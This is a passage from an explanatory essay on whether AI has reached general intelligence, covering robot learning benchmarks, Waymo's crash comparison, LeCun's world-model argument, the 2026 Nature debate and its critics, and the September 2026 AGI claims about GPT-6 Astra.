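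Moravec's paradox now applies best to using hands in unfamiliar places. It no longer applies to everything Moravec had in mind, since software recognises faces and objects very well, and legged robots trained in simulation can cross rough ground and recover from a shove.

Evolution may also be only part of the explanation. Lack of data may contribute, since the web contains trillions of words but people rarely record the forces their fingers apply to a cup. If lack of data is the main obstacle, the gap should shrink as developers collect more. The examples are also selective, because they leave out the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both.

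### From images to movements

*Vision-language-action models*, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, usually start as models trained on pictures and text, so they already contain some information about what a cup looks like. Developers then train them on recordings of people steering robots. Each moment in a recording pairs the images and the instruction with the movement the person directed the robot to make, and training adjusts the model so that its output is closer to that movement.

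Some early models predicted movements in the same way as words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided each part of a movement, such as how far to move left or right, into 256 steps and predicted the number of the step. Many newer models use *flow matching*, which turns random numbers into a movement. If a is the recorded movement and z is a random number, training gives the model a mixture of the two,

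x = (1 − t) × z + t × a,

where t is between 0 and 1, and the model learns to predict a − z, the change that leads from the random number to the movement. Suppose the person moved the arm 10 millimetres and the random number is 2. Halfway between them, x is 6 and the right prediction is 8. To act, the model starts from fresh random numbers and follows its own predictions in small steps. In practice it does this for a whole list of numbers, which may cover a second of movement.

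If half the people in the recordings moved the arm to the left of a vase and half to the right, a model that predicted the average movement would steer the arm into the vase. Flow matching avoids this because it lets a model produce a movement to one side or the other.

But recordings are scarce. DROID, a large public collection, has about 350 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. The recordings also mostly show successful attempts, so a robot that drifts off course can quickly reach a situation that no recording covers. Developers try to reduce this problem with reinforcement learning and practice in simulation.

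### Robots in unfamiliar conditions

Moving a camera can make a robot fail. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot had to put a battery in a box, take headphones off a stand and close a laptop. A model trained on several camera views succeeded far less often when the cameras were in new positions, and its successes with the headphones fell from 25 out of 30 to 5. A second model, trained to act consistently across views, did better.

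*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a cheap test set-up that other laboratories can copy, and reports more than 800 runs of seven models. The table includes its results for ACT, but ACT is a small design from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

| Model | Tasks | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on several camera views | Battery, headphones, laptop | 80 of 90 (89%) | 48 of 90 (53%) |
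| Also trained for consistency | Battery, headphones, laptop | 79 of 90 (88%) | 67 of 90 (74%) |
| ACT | Including moving bread, stacking blocks and folding a towel | 18% of 50 runs | 8% of 40 runs |

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) describes a test of the MolmoB0T models that was closer to ordinary use. Each model made 120 attempts to pick up objects and place them somewhere else, in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. MolmoB0T's developers reported that their best model, trained entirely in simulation, succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 39% for π0.5, a leading model trained on recordings of real robots. Simulation can evidently make up for some of the shortage of recordings, at least for simple jobs like these.

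These tests are small because someone usually has to put the objects back in place after each run. Five successes in 30 runs, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 34%. *H-VLA* (2026) used 228 runs for each of its main models, which is a lot for a robot study.

The results above also include no human scores. A person using their own hands would succeed at nearly all these tasks, but a fairer comparison would be a person steering the same arm and seeing only through its cameras. People already steer such arms through similar tasks to record training data, so the models, rather than the arms, probably cause much of the shortfall.

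### Waymo's 56.7 million miles

Driverless cars show that a machine can be very good at one physical task. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo published a comparison of the company's cars with human drivers, based on 56.7 million miles the cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The human benchmark came from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The study counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (uncertainty range 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They were not significantly worse than the human benchmark in any of the 11 types of crash.

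The comparison has several limits:

- Waymo's own staff did the analysis, although a scientific journal published it.
- The human average includes drunk and tired drivers and older cars. It is the right standard for whether Waymo's cars make roads safer, but not for whether they drive better than a careful, sober person.
- Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. That is too few to compare deaths.
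- The cars worked in areas that Waymo had mapped in detail, and remote staff could advise them when they were unsure.

These results fit Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of Waymo's car as highly autonomous but narrow. Driving also differs from most manual work. A car has to steer, accelerate, brake and avoid touching things, whereas a kitchen robot has to touch nearly everything it works with.

### LeCun's objection to language models

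LeCun, who also denies that human intelligence is general, has argued for several years that language models lack the world model that planning requires. His argument is roughly this:

1. To plan, a system has to predict what each possible action would do to the world.
2. Text contains little of the knowledge such predictions require, such as how a full cup behaves when someone tilts it.
3. Language models learn mainly by predicting text.
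4. Therefore they cannot plan reliably in the physical world, however large they become.

He supports the second step with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has received about 10^14 bytes of visual data. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens come to about the same amount at three bytes each. But bytes are a poor measure of useful information, because successive views of a wall, for example, are almost identical. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data, yet they can reason and plan perfectly well.

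LeCun's alternative is to train a model to predict an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every pixel or word. He and his colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, carries out the first movement of the most promising one, and plans again. In two laboratories not included in its training data, it moved objects to the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. This shows that planning with such a model can work for simple tasks, though other designs might also be able to do them.

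In 2025, Keyon Vafa, whose team studied the taxi directions, found better evidence for LeCun's worry. He and his colleagues trained a small model on the paths of planets, and it predicted their positions accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. So a model can predict events well without having learned what causes them.

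Other results count against a general claim that language models cannot plan. Augusto Corrêa and his colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as a strong specialised program. It solved fewer when they replaced the names in the problems with meaningless ones, which suggests that familiar words had helped, but the drop was smaller than in earlier models. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to plan, although those games are far simpler than a kitchen.

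LeCun's conclusion is therefore more convincing for physical action than for planning in general. His third step is also becoming less accurate, because developers now train models on pictures, video and the results of the models' own actions. *Sensorimotor Alignment* includes six *world action models*, which learn to predict both what a robot's cameras will see and how it should move. These models use part of LeCun's idea, but many of them predict the images themselves, which he considers a mistake.

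## The argument that human-level general intelligence already exists

LeCun thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, claim that they already have. Two of the four are philosophers, and the others work on machine learning and linguistics. They wrote the piece as an invited commentary for the journal *Nature* in February. It reports no new experiments, and argues instead about how to interpret results that many readers already knew:

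1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth is competence in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is doing well in them. Clear cases, especially people, show how much is enough.
3. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superintelligence.
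4. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
5. Current language models do at least as well as we require of people.
6. So, to the extent that individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence for the fifth step. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think models had reached the first two by early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra existed, and that the third is unnecessary because hardly anyone reaches it.

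### How much breadth is enough?

Some people, including LeCun, reject the first premise, that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set this view aside as too far from most discussion of AI. They could also have pointed out that it makes little difference to a conditional conclusion, because models may still match human intelligence even if neither has general intelligence.

The second premise has drawn more criticism. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the premise breaks three rules of good definition. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. It is too broad, because an imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. And it lists the effects of intelligence instead of its essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but its chemical composition is what makes it water. Feser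 thinks the essence of intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

The charge of circularity is easy to answer, because one can list the tasks without the word "cognitive", as Hendrycks and Burnell did. The other two are harder. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid a strict definition and work from examples, including Einstein, imagined aliens and oracles. People also learned to recognise gold from examples, long before anyone knew about atoms, but they later found that real gold shares a hidden structure that some convincing samples lacked. Starting from examples therefore leaves open whether the process behind intelligent behaviour matters.

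Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, finds an inconsistency in the same premise. Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but when critics object that models have no bodies, they call the demand for a body anthropocentric. Story points out that the definition was already anthropocentric. If controlling one's limbs is a cognitive task, it is one that models can't do, and if it isn't, we need a reason for leaving it out.

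*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, objects to moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because many people use "AGI" to mean superintelligence and the word brings to mind the robots of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*. Chen and colleagues do distinguish AGI from superintelligence, but a reader who sees only the claim that AGI is here will probably take it to mean more than the argument supports. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of abilities, so the answer to the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

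Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply that *Nature* published, that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that its meaning stayed broadly stable for years. This history is too tidy, because Gubrud's, Goertzel's and OpenAI's definitions conflict with one another, and the Legg-Hutter definition that the reply cites is of intelligence, not AGI.

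Few critics dispute the third premise, but it justifies less than it seems to. Since nobody can do everything, a system doesn't have to speak Finnish or understand quantum physics, which most people can't do either. But human variation gives us no reason to overlook the lack of an ability that nearly every adult has, such as remembering next week what they learned today.

### From performance to intelligence

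The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, objects to judging people and machines by the same evidence. We can normally tell at a glance that an apple in a shop grew on a tree. If we knew that the shop also sold skilful imitations, a glance would not be enough. Similarly, when a person answers a hard question unaided, we know that a human brain produced the answer, and that knowledge is part of our evidence.

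An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before an exam we think a test-taker is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and anyone with the ability has a 90% chance of passing. If the test-taker passes, the odds that they have the ability are 90% divided by the chance that someone without it would pass.

| Test-taker | Chance of passing without the ability | Odds of having the ability after a pass |
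|---|---|---|
| Person without notes | 1% | 90 to 1 |
| Model that may have trained on the questions | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| The same model with newly written questions | 5% | 18 to 1 |

So the same result can be much weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Maudlin goes further and says that for present-day computers the inference from behaviour to intelligence fails. But testers can restore much of the inference's strength by ruling out other explanations of the result, as they do when they write new questions. Maudlin's example of another explanation is a lookup table like Block's, which is too big to exist, so critics need a different explanation for what real models do.

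In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the mechanism of language models is enough to explain their behaviour, without appealing to intelligence. We explain people's behaviour by their intelligence because we don't fully know how human minds work and so have no alternative. But we built language models, and we know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks that establishing AGI would therefore require behaviour that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain.

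It is hard to see how any machine could pass that test, because a mechanism produces everything a machine does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained how the brain produces every remark we make, yet we would not conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. The term "token prediction" describes what a model learns to do in its first stage of training, but it explains little about how the trained network does it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was predicting tokens when it wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit", but researchers could not explain the line until they found that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance.

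Feser thinks we can rule out intelligence in computers from how they work, without asking whether it best explains their behaviour. We don't ask whether real magic best explains a show by the magicians Penn and Teller, because we know their methods can only produce tricks. Computers, he says, are similarly limited because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. However, neurons also respond only to physical signals, and the comparison assumes that intelligence, like magic, can't come from ordinary physical processes, which is the point in dispute.

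Whether simulating something amounts to doing it also depends on what is simulated. A simulated calculator gives real answers, even though a simulated storm produces no real rain. Reasoning from one proposition to another, which is part of Feser's own definition, seems more like the calculator. Grasping a concept may be different, and on that point his argument is essentially Searle's.

Salvaggio (2026) makes a more practical objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers design language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so treating such text as evidence of thought is circular. This is a good reason to give little weight to fluent conversation, but it applies much less where answers can be checked without relying on a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard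 to distinguish from one that can.

A 2025 study by Quattrociocchi and colleagues offers evidence that people and language models can give the same answers but handle uncertainty differently. Both judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their verdicts often agreed. When evidence was thin or conflicting, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a firm verdict, while models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was stated in the material they were shown. A score based only on the verdicts would miss this serious weakness in judgement, although the weakness doesn't prove that the models lacked intelligence, since people can be overconfident too.

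### Ten objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections to their conclusion. According to these, language models:

- only parrot their training data
- lack world models
- understand nothing but words
- have no bodies
- lack agency
- have no sense of self
- learn inefficiently
- hallucinate, or make false statements with confidence
- bring too little economic benefit
- have an alien kind of intelligence.

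The objections about parroting, world models, agency and learning are the hardest to answer.

If models only recombined patterns from their training data, they should fail on really new problems. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) reports the reply that models have solved unpublished mathematical problems. Several commenters on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* object that models can interpolate between known examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter answers that when data have very many dimensions, almost every new input lies beyond the known examples.

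If we measure one feature of n random examples, a new example is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, and only the two end places are outside the range. The chance that it falls within the range is therefore (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1), which is 99.8% for 1,000 examples. With 1,000 unrelated features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. With 10,000 features it is about two in a billion. By this standard models extrapolate nearly all the time, so the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation doesn't separate familiar problems from new ones.

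Results in mathematics are more informative. A commenter on Leiter Reports quotes a paper from early 2026 on AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, some supposedly new solutions were already in the literature, and the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it reported on. The solutions that were new showed only modest originality, but they were more than repetition, and most people's work is no more original.

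In reply to the second objection, Chen and colleagues say that having a world model requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A model that correctly predicts that a dropped glass would break and a dropped pillow would not has some of that ability. This definition usefully makes the objection testable, but Chen and colleagues don't show how well models do on the test. Vafa's taxi models, for example, did much worse once the researchers closed some streets, the kind of change a world model is supposed to handle.

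Chen and colleagues accept that models lack independent goals and usually act only when someone gives them a task. But they argue that an oracle that did nothing except answer questions correctly when asked would still be intelligent. Will Conner, in another comment on Daily Nous, calls this argument too quick. He thinks it plausible that *general* intelligence requires a system to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, so an oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to him or to their other critics.

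We can answer part of his objection by separating initiative from planning. Someone who waits until a friend asks for help is no less intelligent for waiting, but if she could never work out the steps needed to help, that would be a failure of intelligence. The hotel's coding agent waited for instructions, then set its own subgoals and revised them when the evidence changed. So it lacked initiative but had some of the adaptability that Conner requires.

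One objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that standard and the other took one. Elisa Freschi replies on Daily Nous that the gap between a child and a model is far too large for this comparison. Chollet would add that intelligence is how quickly someone learns.

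The chess comparison also leaves out future learning. Both masters can study a new opening and still know it months later. A model with fixed weights can't do this unless an external system stores notes for it, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks's profile. None of the ten objections is specifically about this weakness, although it affects far more ordinary tasks than slow learning in the past does.

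### The September declarations

In September 2026, two company leaders made a similar claim with much less argument. On the 3rd, Brockman told reporters that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves. On the 6th, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang announced on X that AGI had arrived and credited GPT-6 Astra. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), his post also mentioned the 100,000 NVIDIA chips on which OpenAI had trained the model. Huang's remarks on Lex Fridman's podcast in March had already caused a dispute about AGI (Fortune, 2026).

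Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre. This doesn't make him wrong. However, OpenAI did not use the term "AGI" in its official launch posts. On the day of Huang's post, it published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

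Neither man gave a test, and AGI Society found no particular definition in their statements. The Next Web, however, says that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter's own wording is systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system might meet one of these standards and not the other, so it matters which one Brockman meant.

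### Which tests has Astra taken?

Neither statement included a test, so AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. The table lists some of these tests and the evidence available in September.

| Proposed test | What the system has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse as a person would | Only from earlier GPT models |
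| Lovelace test | Create something that its designers can't account for through its design | Only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | Beat the human baseline on most levels, with one of two harnesses |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2%, with tools |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6%, as reported by OpenAI |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | No reported attempt |
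| Robot student test | Take university courses and earn a degree | No reported attempt |

The only clear success is on ARC-AGI-3, which has a human baseline to beat, and ARC Prize does not regard even that as proof of AGI. The other percentages can't be counted as passes or failures, because nobody set a pass mark for AGI. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam come from experts in dozens of subjects, and no single person could be expected to know most of the answers, so 57% is a better score than it may sound.

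The Lovelace test has a different problem. A model could pass it because its developers know too little about the model, without having created anything remarkable. The test's designers meant it to detect creativity, at a time when programmers could usually explain what their programs did. Developers today can't explain in detail how a large network produces even a dull paragraph. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

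AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Soon after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, which independent experts had yet to check, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is right, the fact that several systems each excel at something is not evidence that any one of them is general.

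The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of what AGI involves. He expects there will never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is by definition general. This is a reason to prefer a set of varied tasks with an agreed threshold.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up such a set for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Forrester reports that Marcus replied to Huang within hours, accused him of offering no evidence or definitions, and turned to these ten tasks. In outline, a system has to:

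- follow a new film and explain its plot and the characters' motives
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check
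- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.

Marcus and Brundage count success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. Three of the tasks are prize-level achievements beyond nearly everyone, and a system would need at least one of them to reach eight. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. It adds that Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks's definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

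The objection is right if someone uses the list to show that a system is *not* AGI, because almost every adult would also fall short of eight. But Marcus and Brundage proposed eight successes as evidence *for* generality, and passing a test can be evidence of general intelligence even if most generally intelligent beings would fail it. Winning a Nobel Prize, for example, is good evidence that someone is clever, even though most clever people never win one.

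Nobody seems to have published a judged result for Astra on all ten tasks. Its scores on the ARC games are relevant to the video-game task, though those games are much smaller than commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of formalising mathematics, but one proof, prepared with the company's help, is weak evidence of how reliably it could handle others.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

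*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites a survey that seems to count against its conclusion. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported that 76% of leading researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question did not cover whether any existing system already had general intelligence, or whether current approaches would succeed if researchers added something new, such as lasting memory.

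The answers also depend on both what respondents predicted and how they defined AGI. Two researchers could expect the same machines in ten years, and one might still answer "unlikely" because she thinks AGI has to include physical skill. We therefore can't infer from the 76% how many respondents would have rejected the standard that Chen and colleagues use. Their answers also predate GPT-5 and every model in the September debate.

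To separate the two kinds of disagreement, we can ask whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same results for every test.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can models solve problems unlike any in their training? | Fact | New tasks that no developer could have prepared for |
| Do they know when they are likely to be wrong? | Fact | Comparing their stated confidence with how often they are right |
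| Can they predict what happens in changed circumstances? | Fact | Altering a familiar situation and checking the predictions |
| Does general intelligence require initiative or physical skill? | Definition | Agreement on what the term is for |
| Could a machine that did everything people do still be only simulating intelligence? | Definition | An argument about the nature of intelligence, since no test result would decide it |

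Most of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case is empirical, and some of it is already out of date. They wrote early in 2026 that language models struggle with long tasks, but by February METR's estimates of the task length that the best agents could handle had reached about 12 hours. Their evidence about overconfidence also comes from older models, and testers could repeat that study on newer ones. Feser's argument, by contrast, doesn't depend on there being any behaviour that computers will never produce, so better test results would give him no reason to change his mind.

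Lasting memory raises both an empirical question and a question of definition. Testers can check whether a system retains what it learned a week earlier, provided they specify whether they are testing the model alone or the agent with its notes. Whether a system that forgets can do "almost all" cognitive tasks depends on how many tasks need such memory and how many exceptions "almost all" allows. Chen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary and any exact threshold is arbitrary. That is reasonable, but it makes their article's subtitle, "The evidence is clear", hard to justify. With a vague boundary, the evidence is clear only for systems well past it, and a model that can win a mathematics olympiad but has no memory of it the next day is a borderline case.
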